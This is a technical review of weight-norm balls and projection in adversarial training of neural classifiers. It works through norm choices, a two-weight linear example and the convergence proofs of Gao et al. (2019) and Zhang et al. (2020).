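# Weight-Norm Constraints in Adversarial Training: Effects on Optimisation, Accuracy and Robustness

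## Adversarial training, weight-norm balls and projection

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier, usually a neural network, resistant to small deliberate changes in its inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used ordinary training to produce a network that correctly classified 99.2% of test images of handwritten digits, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack on the pixels. Adversarial training instead fits the network to attacked inputs, generated anew at every training step against the network's current weights.

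A weight-norm constraint requires a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to stay within a fixed distance of a chosen point. The permitted weights form a ball. The constraint is usually enforced by projection, which replaces the weights with the nearest point of the ball whenever an update carries them outside it. Theorists who prove that adversarial training converges often include this step, but practitioners almost never do. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) used projection in their experiments for *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* and noted that it is uncommon. The constraint's effect on a network depends on the centre of the ball, its radius and the norm that measures distance, so a claim about "norm-constrained" adversarial training is hard to interpret if it leaves out any of these.

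### The objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as one optimisation nested inside another:

min over w of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, w the weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. S is the set of allowed perturbations, typically every δ whose norm is at most some input budget ε, and E averages over the data. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst permitted change to the input. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep this loss low.

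Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack and perturbation budget, and is hard to interpret unless both are reported. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Robust accuracy was 45.8% against a 20-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 255.

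One training step with a weight constraint has three parts.

1. Attack the input. Starting from x or a random point near it, take several small steps that raise the loss, and bring the input back into the allowed set after each one: x′ ← Π(x′ + α·sign(∇ₓL(w, x′, y))). Here α is the step size and Π the projection onto the set of inputs within the budget.
2. Update the weights. Hold x′ fixed and take an ordinary gradient step with learning rate η: ŵ = w − η∇L(w, x′, y), where the gradient is now with respect to w.
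3. Project the weights. If ŵ lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point of the ball.

Mądry and colleagues stop after the second part. They justify the weight step by Danskin's theorem, which says that the gradient at an exact worst-case input gives a descent direction for the whole min-max objective. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions do not hold in their setting, because their networks are not differentiable everywhere and the attack only approximates the worst case. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. Their argument does not require a limit on the weights.

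"Projected gradient descent", or PGD, can refer to the first part or to the second and third together. In the literature on attacks it nearly always means the first. *Adversarial Training for Gradient Descent* (2021) describes "PGD adversarial training" as projected ascent on the perturbations followed by a plain gradient step on the weights. In the main theorem of *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019), projected gradient descent acts on the weights, and the attack can be any rule that maps an input to a point in its allowed set. So a network that "was trained with PGD" may or may not have had its weights constrained to a ball. Wang and colleagues used both projections in the same run. From here on, "input attack" means projected ascent on the perturbations, and "weight projection" means projecting the weights back into their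 ball.

A third ball in this literature limits a temporary change to the weights and leaves the learned weights unconstrained, though it is easy to mistake for a weight constraint. It is used in adversarial weight perturbation, a technique that *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) refines. The training program adds a harmful change v to the weights w, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and then removes v. The size of v may not exceed a fixed fraction of the size of w.

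### Where the ball sits and how it measures distance

An origin-centred ball contains all weights with ‖w‖ ≤ B. It limits how large the weights can get, and therefore how steeply the network's output can change. An initialisation-centred ball contains all weights with ‖w − w₀‖ ≤ r, where w₀ is the vector of random initial weights. It limits how far the weights can move during training, whatever their size. When a network is very wide and r is small, the network behaves almost linearly in its weights throughout training. Theorists call this the lazy regime and favour it because they can prove results about it.

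The double bars can stand for several norms, and the choice matters for a weight matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is the Euclidean length of the matrix read as one long vector. A per-neuron norm is the largest Euclidean length of any neuron's incoming weights. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

A layer with two neurons whose incoming weights are (3, 0) and (0, 3) has a Frobenius norm of about 4.24, a per-neuron norm of 3 and a spectral norm of 3. If the second neuron's weights change to (3, 0), the Frobenius and per-neuron norms stay the same, but the spectral norm rises to about 4.24 because the input (1, 0) now activates both neurons. Both versions of the layer satisfy a per-neuron limit of 3, but only the first satisfies a spectral limit of 3.

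The theoretical papers limit different distances. Gao and colleagues limit the Frobenius distance of each layer from its initial value to R/√m, where m is the width, the number of hidden units in a layer. Wang and colleagues limit the distance of each neuron to C₀/√m, which allows a layer of m neurons to move by up to C₀ in the Frobenius norm. If R and C₀ are equal, that is √m times as far as Gao and colleagues allow. Whether a radius is large also depends on the scale of the initial weights, which differs between the papers. Gao and colleagues draw the hidden weights of their deep network with variance 2/m, while Wang and colleagues draw theirs with variance 1.

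The spectral norm has the most direct connection to robustness. In a plain network with ReLU units (which pass positive signals and block negative ones), the product of the layers' spectral norms bounds how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compared two small networks with clean accuracy of about 45% on CIFAR-10. The network with a bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy as the attack budget grew than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. This is suggestive, but the two runs also used different optimisers, and neither involved adversarial training. The bound also comes from a limit centred on the origin, whereas a spectral ball centred on the initial weights gives such a bound only through the spectral norm of those weights plus the ball's radius.

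For a Euclidean ball, projection has a simple closed form, which Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, derive by shifting the centre to the origin and back:

π(ŵ) = w₀ + (ŵ − w₀) / max(1, ‖ŵ − w₀‖/r)

If ŵ lies within r of the centre w₀, the denominator is 1 and ŵ stays the same. If it lies outside, the formula shortens its displacement from w₀ to length r and keeps the direction. Setting w₀ = 0 centres the ball at the origin. If each layer or neuron has its own limit, the program applies the formula to each in turn.

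Other norms need other projections. Capping every singular value (the factors by which a matrix stretches along its principal directions) at a spectral limit gives the nearest matrix within that limit. Exact capping is slow, so Newhouse and colleagues approximate it with polynomials. Spectral normalisation, an older method, divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value. This also enforces a limit, but it shrinks the small singular values along with the large ones. Gouk and colleagues take a similar shortcut with a norm based on absolute row sums, rescaling each row that exceeds the limit even though the result is not the nearest matrix. The classical convergence guarantee for projected methods assumes the true Euclidean projection and plain gradient steps. Gouk and colleagues call combining projection with Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the gradient, purely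 heuristic.

### Hard limits and penalties

A penalty is the more common way to keep weights small or close to a starting point. The trainer adds a term such as (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the loss, and its gradient pulls the weights towards w₀ throughout training. Weight decay, which most practitioners use, is the soft counterpart of a limit centred on the origin. Unlike a penalty, which sets no maximum distance, projection changes the weights only when a step takes them outside the ball, and it always returns them to the ball.

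For linear models with a convex loss, a penalty and projection onto a ball are interchangeable, since each penalty strength λ has a matching radius with the same solution. Gouk and colleagues argue that this equivalence fails for deep networks because it holds at stationary points, where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, whereas practitioners stop training when accuracy levels off. In their runs with a penalty, the training loss was often still falling at that point. With projection, many layers finished exactly on the boundary of their ball, while the layers' distances from the centre showed no such pattern with the penalty.

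Their accuracy results mostly favour the hard limit. They fine-tuned ResNet-101, a large image network, inside a Frobenius ball around its pre-trained weights, and reached 69.6% on a dataset of aircraft types, against 60.2% with a penalty on the same distance. On another dataset, Caltech, the penalty did better, with 79.9% against 78.5%. All of these are clean accuracies, and keeping weights near a pre-trained centre is much better than keeping them near a random one.

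Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2021), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, found the reverse. Their defence injects learned noise before the final layer and includes a training term that rewards large weights, so the weights need a constraint. They tried a penalty and a projected norm limit, both relative to the origin, and the penalty worked better. They did not use adversarial training either, so neither result establishes which method works better with it. Henry Gouk co-wrote both papers, which makes it less likely that one group's habits explain the disagreement.

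Weight decay can also act as a hard limit on the norm, as projection does. This happens under Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate η. Each step adds at most η to the norm and decay removes ηλ‖w‖, so growth has to stop at ‖w‖ = 1/λ, as Newhouse and colleagues explain. But *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) points out that projected training can settle at a good solution inside the ball, while decay keeps shrinking the weights and may pull them away from it.

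### A linear example

A classifier with two weights can illustrate most of the issues here. It predicts +1 when w·x is positive and −1 otherwise. One training input is x = (1, 0.5), with label y = +1, and the attacker can move x by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5.

The attacker's best move is straight against w, which lowers w·x by 0.5‖w‖. What remains is the robust margin:

robust margin = w·x − 0.5‖w‖

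If the robust margin is positive, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), falls as the margin rises, so the worst-case loss is the loss at the robust margin. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that the inner maximisation has a closed form like this for every convex, decreasing loss on a linear classifier, so no iterative attack is necessary.

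The norm in the formula is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of w as the largest value of |w·z| over all z whose original norm is at most 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the attacker can instead change each coordinate by up to c, the subtracted term is c times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) analyses a loss with this term.

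Suppose an update has produced w = (3, 4), so w·x = 5 and ‖w‖ = 5. With an attacker's budget of 0.5, the robust margin is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and the loss is about 0.08. Projecting w onto an origin-centred Euclidean ball of radius 2 multiplies it by 2/5, which gives (1.2, 1.6). The robust margin drops to 2 − 1 = 1 and the loss rises to about 0.31, roughly four times as much. The classifier is as robust as before, because its decision boundary has not moved and x still lies at distance w·x/‖w‖ = 1 from it, twice the attacker's budget.

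The robustness of a linear classifier depends on the direction of w, and a ball of any radius centred at the origin contains vectors in every direction. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) includes a training procedure for linear separators that fixes ‖w‖ at 1. The procedure counts margin violations, and because ‖w‖ = 1, the attack lowers each margin by ε.

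The radius limits how low the logistic loss can go. At norm 2, the best weights point in the direction of x and give a robust margin of about 1.24 and a loss of about 0.26. No weights inside the ball give a lower loss. The corresponding penalty has λ ≈ 0.07 and would lead to the same weights at full convergence. However, a single decay step with learning rate 0.1 would shorten (3, 4) only from length 5 to about 4.97, whereas projection shortens it to 2 immediately.

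The term 0.5‖w‖ does not keep the weights small by itself, although it resembles the penalties of ridge regression and the lasso. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) observes that, for squared loss, the adversarial solutions generally differ from the ridge and lasso ones. With logistic loss, once the robust margin is positive, doubling w doubles the margin, so scaling w up always lowers the loss. Feng and Paudice prove, for per-coordinate attacks on data that some linear classifier can separate robustly, that the weights grow at least logarithmically in the number of steps, so any origin-centred ball, however large, will eventually constrain them.

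The next example keeps the Euclidean norm but changes the centre of the ball. The initial weights are w₀ = (0, −1), which misclassify x, and training must stay within distance 0.5 of them. The largest w·x in this ball is −0.5 + 0.5‖x‖, or about 0.06, so training can find weights that classify x correctly. But every w in the ball has length at least 0.5, so the attacker can always reduce the margin by at least 0.25. The robust margin is therefore negative throughout the ball, with a maximum of about −0.33. No choice of optimiser, training attack or number of steps can make the classifier robust at x while the weights stay in this ball.

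A ball of the same radius centred on the origin would have been harmless, because it contains (0.3, 0.4), which has a robust margin of 0.25. A ball centred on w₀ needs a radius above about 0.45 to contain weights that give a correct clean prediction, and above 0.8 to contain weights that give a robust one. Rescaling the weights after training would not help, because it leaves their direction unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove a far more general result of this kind for wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime.

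In the literature, a weight-norm ball affects optimisation, clean accuracy and robust accuracy, and it can easily help one and harm another. Limiting the weights can make convergence easier to prove. Feng and Paudice show that even for linear models without a limit, for any number of training steps there is a dataset on which the adversarial loss is still above a constant that depends only on the attacker's budget. Inside a bounded ball, textbook results for convex losses give a uniform convergence rate, but only towards the best weights in the ball, which may be poor. Clean accuracy depends on whether the ball contains weights that fit the unperturbed data, as the ball around (0, −1) barely did. For robust accuracy, the ball must also contain weights with a margin that survives the attack, and for real networks that margin has to hold on test inputs not used in training.

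## Gao et al. (2019): a convergence proof that needs projection

The textbook guarantee for a bounded ball assumes a convex loss, but a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights. Gao and colleagues were the first to prove a comparable result for adversarial training of deep networks. Their proof relies on projection to keep each layer's weights within a Frobenius distance of R/√m of their initial values.

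### The network and its ball

The network takes an input x of length 1 in d dimensions. A fixed random matrix A maps x to m numbers, H hidden layers of m ReLU units process them, and a fixed random vector a turns the result into a single output:

x⁽⁰⁾ = Ax,  x⁽ʰ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ʰ⁾x⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾) for h = 1, …, H,  f(W, x) = a·x⁽ᴴ⁾

Training changes only the hidden matrices W⁽ʰ⁾. The entries of A and of each W⁽ʰ⁾ start with variance 2/m, and those of a with variance 1. ReLU removes about half of a signal's squared length, and the factor of 2 in the variance makes up for this, so signals keep a length near 1 however many layers they pass through. This design and many of the lemmas about it come from *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018), which covers training without an attacker.

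The allowed set is

B(R) = { W : ‖W⁽ʰ⁾ − W₀⁽ʰ⁾‖_F ≤ R/√m for every layer h }

where W₀ holds the initial weights. A hidden matrix starts with a Frobenius norm of about √(2m), so with 1,000 units per layer and R = 10 it may move by only 0.7% of its starting norm. That is still enough to change the network's answers. The output's gradient with respect to a layer can have a norm of order √m, so a move of length R/√m can shift the output by an amount of order R.

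Let L_A(W) be the average loss on the n training examples after an attack has perturbed them, and L_*(W) the average loss under the worst permitted perturbations. Each step computes V = W_t − α∇L_A(W_t), holding the attacked inputs fixed, then projects V onto B(R) to get W_{t+1}.

### What Theorem 4.1 guarantees

The theorem requires a loss that is convex and smooth in the network's output, has a bounded slope, and equals zero when the output matches the label. For a target accuracy ε, it has three more conditions, each up to a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified:

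- width m of at least max(R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, d²)
- step size α of at most ε/(mH²)
- number of steps T of about R²/(mαε)

With high probability over the initial weights, training then satisfies

min over t of L_A(W_t) ≤ min over W in B(R) of L_*(W) + ε

With the largest permitted step size, T is of order R²H²/ε², which does not depend on the width.

The left-hand side is the loss of the best iterate. The final weights may be worse, so anyone relying on the theorem would have to track the attacked training loss and keep the best weights found. The left-hand side also uses the attack from training, while the right-hand side uses the worst case. If the attack finds the exact worst case, the best iterate's worst-case training loss is within ε of the lowest achievable in the ball. The inequality still holds if the attack leaves every input unchanged, but it then bounds only the clean training loss.

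Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, object that the benchmark on the right-hand side of the inequality may itself be poor, and call the projection step "artificial". Both sides of the inequality are averages over training examples, so the theorem bounds neither clean nor robust accuracy on test data, even when the benchmark is close to zero. Gao and colleagues list robust generalisation as an open question, and note that extra capacity appears to help robust training much more than robust performance on new data.

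Gao and colleagues' width condition does not depend on the number of training examples, n, because they only compare the trained network with the best one in the ball. Allen-Zhu and colleagues need a width that grows with the 24th power of n because they prove that the training loss approaches zero. In Gao and colleagues' result, n still affects how large R must be for the best network in the ball to have a low loss.

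Greater depth only makes the conditions stricter. One conference reviewer of Gao et al. found this very counter-intuitive, since depth at least sometimes helps in practice. The version under review required width exponential in the depth H. The sixteenth power of H is a big improvement, but the required width still grows with every added layer.

### Why the usual argument fails

Without an attacker, no projection is necessary. Allen-Zhu and colleagues first show that, near the initial weights, a large loss always comes with a large gradient. They then show that a small step along the gradient lowers the loss by nearly as much as a linear approximation predicts. Each step therefore reduces the loss by at least a fixed fraction. Because the loss falls geometrically and the gradients shrink with it, the weights settle close to their initial values.

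An attack breaks this argument because it makes the training inputs depend on the weights. If the attack moves each pixel up or down according to the sign of a gradient, a tiny change in the weights can flip a sign and send that pixel to the opposite end of its range, which can make the loss jump. L_A therefore need not be continuous in W, so a linear approximation cannot guarantee that a step lowers it. The lower bound on the gradient also fails, because its proof relies on a fixed set of well-separated inputs.

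### The regret argument

Gao and colleagues replace steady decrease with a result from online learning. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes the setting as a repeated game. In each round a learner picks a point in a convex set, an adversary picks a convex loss function, and the learner takes a gradient step and projects back into the set. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single point in hindsight. With suitable step sizes, regret after T rounds is at most

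(3/2)·G·D·√T

where D is the diameter of the set and G bounds the length of the gradients. Average regret therefore shrinks like 1/√T. The bound holds even if the adversary sees the learner's point before choosing, and successive loss functions may have nothing in common.

In adversarial training, the attack is the adversary. Let ℓ_t(W) be the average loss of a network with weights W on the inputs that the attack produced at step t. Because those inputs are fixed, ℓ_t is continuous in W even where L_A is not. ℓ_t is not convex, but most of the proof shows that it is close enough to convex. Let W_* be the weights in B(R) with the lowest worst-case loss, and let d_t be the Frobenius distance from W_t to W_*.

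1. **Near-convexity.** Inside B(R), the network's gradient with respect to its weights stays close to its initial value, and the relative change shrinks like m^(−1/6), up to a logarithm. The network is therefore almost linear in its weights. A convex function of a linear function is convex, so ℓ_t satisfies the usual convexity inequality with a small error e: ℓ_t(W_t) − ℓ_t(W_*) ≤ ⟨∇ℓ_t(W_t), W_t − W_*⟩ + e. The error is of order m^(−1/6)·R^(4/3)·H^(5/2)·√(log m).
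2. **One step.** Expanding the square gives ‖V − W_*‖² = d_t² − 2α⟨∇ℓ_t(W_t), W_t − W_*⟩ + α²‖∇ℓ_t(W_t)‖². Projection cannot increase the distance to W_*, because B(R) is convex and contains W_*. So d_{t+1}² is at most this amount.
3. **From distance to loss.** Combining the two gives d_{t+1}² ≤ d_t² − 2α[ℓ_t(W_t) − ℓ_t(W_*)] + 2αe + α²G², where G² is of order mH².
4. **From frozen inputs to the real losses.** By definition ℓ_t(W_t) = L_A(W_t). Also ℓ_t(W_*) ≤ L_*(W_*), since perturbations aimed at W_t cannot hurt W_* more than the worst perturbations for W_* itself.
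5. **Summing.** Adding the inequality over all T steps cancels the intermediate distances. Dividing by 2αT shows that the average of L_A(W_t) exceeds L_*(W_*) by at most d₀²/(2αT) + e + αG²/2. The best iterate is at least as good as the average.

The theorem's conditions come from making each of these error terms smaller than ε. A small enough step size does this for αG²/2. For a fixed number of layers, d₀² is at most of order R²/m, so taking enough steps makes d₀²/(2αT) small enough. Only width can reduce e. Requiring e ≤ ε gives a width of order R⁸H¹⁵/ε⁶ times a cubed logarithm, and raising each exponent by one absorbs the logarithm.

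The fourth step is why the theorem can allow any attack that stays within the permitted set. The proof still holds for a weak attack, but the left-hand side of the guarantee becomes less informative.

Near-convexity has to hold at every input the attack might produce, which is more than Allen-Zhu and colleagues needed. Gao and colleagues observe that changing the input from x to x′ has the same effect on the later layers as slightly changing the first hidden matrix. Lemmas about small weight changes therefore also cover small input changes. To extend this to the whole sphere of inputs, they place a fine grid of points on it and apply the lemmas around each one. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, but the chance of failure at any one of them falls exponentially with a power of the width m. A width of order d² is enough for this fall to outweigh the growth in the number of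 points.

The first step of the proof holds only inside B(R), and the argument needs projection to keep the weights there. Projection does not disrupt the second step, because it never moves the weights away from W_*. Gradients can have a norm of order √m·H, so without projection, T steps could in principle carry the weights RH/ε times as far as the radius allows. This is a worst-case calculation, and the weights may move much less in real training. Gao and colleagues conjecture that deep networks do not need the projection in practice, and their Theorem 5.1 drops it for two-layer networks with smooth activations.

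### What a larger radius costs

At a fixed width, B(2R) contains B(R), so doubling R either lowers the best worst-case loss available or leaves it unchanged. It also makes the network less linear, multiplying the error e by 2^(4/3), or about 2.5. The theorem then requires a much wider network to keep the same ε, because the R-dependent term in the width condition grows by a factor of 2⁹ = 512. The number of steps grows by a factor of 4.

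The following table assumes two hidden layers and ε = 0.1, and sets every unspecified constant to 1. The absolute numbers mean little, but the scaling comes from the theorem.

| R | Width m | Steps T | Distance each layer may move, R/√m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | 400 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1,600 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 6,400 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

The d² term is irrelevant at this scale. For CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 input values, it comes to about 9.4 million.

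The last column shows that the distance each layer is permitted to move, R/√m, shrinks as R grows, because the width m also increases and √m grows faster than R. The permitted moves can nevertheless have a larger effect on the output, because more units contribute to it.

The number of steps is modest throughout, but no one trains layers with hundreds of billions of units, so the theorem does not apply to any practical network, with or without projection. It is useful for explaining how adversarial training could converge at all when the attacked loss jumps around. Convergence inside a ball is of little use if the ball contains no robust weights, as in the linear example with initial weights (0, −1).

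### Whether the ball contains a robust network

Gao and colleagues address this for two-layer networks with a smooth activation. They argue that two layers are enough because a deep network contains a two-layer one, but they do not prove the result for the deep ReLU network of Theorem 4.1. The hidden weights now start with variance 1, and the ball around them has Frobenius radius R. Both the weights and the radius are about √m times as large as before, so the relative size of the ball is similar. Hidden units come in pairs with identical initial weights and opposite output signs, so the initial output is exactly zero.

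The result depends on an assumption about the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how similar two inputs are by comparing the network's gradients at those inputs, averaged over random weights. It defines a space of functions, roughly those that an infinitely wide network could represent while staying linear in its weights. Under Assumption 5.2, this space contains, for every ε, a function whose output is within ε of the correct label at every permitted perturbation of every training example.

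Theorem 5.2 constructs a finite network that approximates such a function. The proof first approximates the function by an average over random hidden units, each with a bounded contribution. It then replaces the full average with a sum over the m/2 pairs of units drawn at initialisation, which adds an error of order R√(d/m). Finally, it moves each unit's weights by order R/√m so that the linearised network matches this sum. The real network differs from the linearised one by order R²/√m. If m is at least of order R⁴/ε², then with probability at least 0.99 the ball contains weights whose worst-case training loss is at most ε.

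The proof determines the radius R from the data, the permitted perturbations and ε, and R must be large when the robust function is complicated. Corollary 5.1 combines this theorem with the projection-free Theorem 5.1 to conclude that adversarial training reaches an attacked training loss of at most ε. The paper's claim that training finds a robust fit therefore comes from its two-layer analysis, and the deep theorem with projection provides only the comparison with the best network in the ball.

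The proof relies mainly on this assumption. Another conference reviewer pointed out that it is unclear whether the assumption is likely to hold, and asked for the introduction to say so. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be false.

For one activation, the square of ReLU, Gao and colleagues do without the assumption. They require only that the permitted regions around differently labelled examples, and the mirror images of those regions, do not overlap. Corollary C.1 then gives an explicit width, which is of order

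(1/ε)^(d+1) · log(1/ε)

times a constant that depends on the data and the perturbations. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and ε = 0.1, the first factor alone is 10⁷⁸⁵.

The exponent comes from requiring accuracy at every point, which matters because an attacker would look for any small patch where the error is large. Gao et al. start from an approximation theorem that bounds only the squared error averaged over the sphere of inputs. An error of size ε can be confined to a patch whose area is of order ε^(d−1), where it adds only about ε^(d+1) to the average. Ruling out every such patch therefore requires an average squared error below that level.

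Fitting data robustly requires some extra capacity. Gao and colleagues prove that any class of classifiers able to fit every set of n well-separated points robustly has a VC dimension of at least order nd. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way.) Without robustness, a VC dimension of order n·log n is enough. But the lower bound for robust fitting grows only linearly with d, so it is no evidence that the exponential width is necessary. Gao and colleagues expected the radius needed in practice to be smaller than their theorem requires, and Zhang and colleagues later replaced the exponential width with a polynomial one for well-separated data.

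## Zhang et al. (2020): a convergence proof without projection

Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why adversarial training works as practitioners run it. They object to Gao and colleagues' projection step because practitioners leave it out. Their theorem covers gradient steps without projection on two-layer ReLU networks. The proof still requires the weights to stay near their random initial values, but taking a limited number of small steps is enough to keep them there.

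### Gao et al.'s theorem for smooth activations

Gao and colleagues had already dropped projection in their Theorem 5.1, but that theorem requires an activation whose slope changes gradually, which rules out ReLU. It uses the same two-layer network and ball B(R) as their existence result, with the network's output scaled by 1/√m. With a width of order R⁴/ε², a step size α of order ε and about √m/α plain gradient steps, training has, with high probability, the same guarantee as in the projected theorem. The ball only defines the benchmark, and the weights may leave it during training.

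The proof again follows the distance d_t from the current weights to W_*, the best weights in the ball. With a smooth activation, the network's gradient changes by at most order 1/√m per unit of movement, so the error in near-convexity is of order d_t²/√m. For some constant c, each step then satisfies

d_{t+1}² ≤ (1 + cα/√m)·d_t² − 2α[L_A(W_t) − L_*(W_*)] + O(α²)

The factor in front of d_t² compounds to at most e over √m/(cα) steps. The inequality holds while the weights are in B(3R), so there are two cases to consider, depending on whether the weights stay in B(3R) throughout the run or leave it at some step.

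- **The weights stay in B(3R).** Summing the inequality over all steps gives the guarantee, much as in the projected proof.
- **The weights leave B(3R).** They started within R of W_* and are now at least 2R away, so the squared distance has grown from at most R² to at least 4R². Compounding accounts for growth to only about 2.72R². The rest requires a step at which the attacked loss was below the benchmark or barely above it, so training had reached its target before the weights left.

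Gao and colleagues believe that smooth activations would also make projection unnecessary in their theorem for deep networks. ReLU is harder to handle because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input becomes positive.

### Zhang et al.'s setting and theorem

Zhang and colleagues keep ReLU and study a network with m hidden units:

f(x) = Σ_r a_r·ReLU(W_r·x + b_r)

The entries of W and b start with variance 1/m, and each a_r is m^(−1/3) or −m^(−1/3) at random. Training changes only W. Inputs have length 1, and the attacker can move them by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ. The loss meets the conditions of Gao and colleagues' theorem, except that its slope is at most 1 and it need not be smooth.

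The theorem also requires well-separated data. Any two training inputs, even with the same label, must be at least δ apart, and some γ > 0 must satisfy γ ≤ δ(δ − 2ρ). Zhang and colleagues consider this assumption natural. For random high-dimensional inputs, δ is about 1.22, and they take ρ to be at most 0.05 in practice, so γ can be as large as 1.38. They also sampled 500 CIFAR-10 training images and measured each one's distance to its nearest neighbour in the training set. Few had a close neighbour, and a trainer could drop those few and accept errors on them.

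For a target loss ε, Theorem 4.1 sets a radius R that is polynomial in (n/ε)^(1/γ), where n is the number of training examples. Its conditions are:

- width m of at least a polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ)
- step size α of order ε·m^(−1/3)
- number of steps T of order R²/ε²

With high probability, the best iterate then has an attacked training loss of at most ε. This bound is absolute rather than relative to the best network in a ball. Like Gao and colleagues' theorem, the result holds for any attack within the budget.

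### The pseudo-network

A ReLU network is linear in its hidden weights as long as no unit switches on or off. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare f with a "pseudo-network" g, in which every unit keeps its initial on/off state:

g(x) = Σ_r a_r·[(W_r − W_r⁰)·x]·1{W_r⁰·x + b_r ≥ 0}

Here W_r⁰ is the initial value of W_r, and the last factor is 1 if unit r is active on input x at initialisation and 0 otherwise. Since that factor does not depend on the trained weights, g is exactly linear in them.

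The two networks nearly agree if no neuron has moved further than R/m^(2/3). A neuron can switch only if its initial signal was within that distance of zero. Initial signals have a typical size of 1/√m, so at most about R·m^(5/6) of the m neurons can switch. Each switch changes the output by at most order m^(−1/3)·R/m^(2/3) = R/m. The total difference is therefore at most of order R²/m^(1/6), which vanishes as the network gets wider. Zhang and colleagues extend the bound to all inputs with a fine grid, as Gao and colleagues did. Here, this step requires a width of about d³.

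They then use the same online-learning argument as Gao and colleagues, with g supplying the convexity. Because training follows the gradient of f rather than that of g, they also have to prove that the two gradients are close, which they do on the condition that no neuron has moved further than m^(−5/8). They conclude in Theorem 5.2 that the average attacked loss over the run is at most ε above the worst-case loss of any network whose neurons all lie within R/m^(2/3) of their initial values.

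### Why the weights stay close

The gradient for neuron r has length at most |a_r| = m^(−1/3), because the loss and ReLU have slopes of at most 1 and the input has length 1. One step therefore moves the neuron by at most α·m^(−1/3), and T steps move it by at most αT·m^(−1/3). Since αT is of order

(ε·m^(−1/3)) · (R²/ε²) = R²·m^(−1/3)/ε

the total movement is at most of order R²/(ε·m^(2/3)).

The step size and step count thus confine the weights to a ball centred on their initial values, with this radius in the per-neuron norm. The ball is R/ε times as large as the one that defines the benchmark. In Gao and colleagues' deep proof, projection rules out a similar overshoot. Zhang and colleagues allow it and make the network wide enough for the proof to work at the greater distance. The gradient comparison requires R²/(ε·m^(2/3)) ≤ m^(−5/8), which rearranges to

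m ≥ (R²/ε)²⁴

With R = 2, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, this is about 3 × 10³⁸ units. The calculation assumes that every step pushes a neuron in the same direction with the largest possible gradient, so the weights may move far less in practice. It also covers only T steps, and a longer run could move the weights out of the region where the proof applies.

### A robust network near the initial weights

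Theorem 5.2 is informative only if some network near the initial weights has a low worst-case loss. Zhang and colleagues construct one from a function that in effect looks up the training labels:

f*(x) = Σ_i y_i·q(x_i·x)

The function q should be close to 1 when x is a perturbed copy of x_i, and close to 0 when x is a perturbed copy of another example. For vectors of length 1, the dot product equals 1 minus half the squared distance. A perturbed copy of x_i lies within ρ of x_i, so their dot product is at least 1 − ρ²/2. A perturbed copy of another example lies at least δ − ρ from x_i, so its dot product with x_i is at most 1 − (δ − ρ)²/2. The gap between these bounds is δ(δ − 2ρ)/2, which explains the definition of γ.

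For q they use a polynomial that rises from about 0 to about 1 within this gap. Its degree is at most (24/γ)·ln(48n/ε). Random ReLU units can approximate the polynomial, but the bound on the required weight changes grows exponentially with its degree. Because the degree is logarithmic in n/ε, this part of the width bound is a power of n/ε with an exponent proportional to 1/γ, so halving γ roughly squares it. The width bound depends only polynomially on the input dimension d, unlike in Gao and colleagues' squared-ReLU result.

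The polynomial bound is still very large at realistic sizes. With 50,000 training examples, ε = 0.1 and γ = 1.38, the formula allows the approximating polynomial a degree of about 295, and the proof's bound on its coefficients is around 10⁵³⁰. Zhang and colleagues would like to remove 1/γ from the exponent. A sharper polynomial is unlikely to achieve this, because a lower bound they cite shows that the degree is already nearly the smallest possible.

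### What dropping projection costs

The table compares Gao and colleagues' projected theorem with the two theorems that omit projection.

| | Gao et al., projected | Gao et al., unprojected | Zhang et al., unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | any number H | one | one |
| Activation | ReLU | smooth | ReLU |
| Separation of training inputs | not needed | not needed | γ > 0 |
| Attacked training loss | within ε of the best in the ball | within ε of the best in the ball | at most ε |
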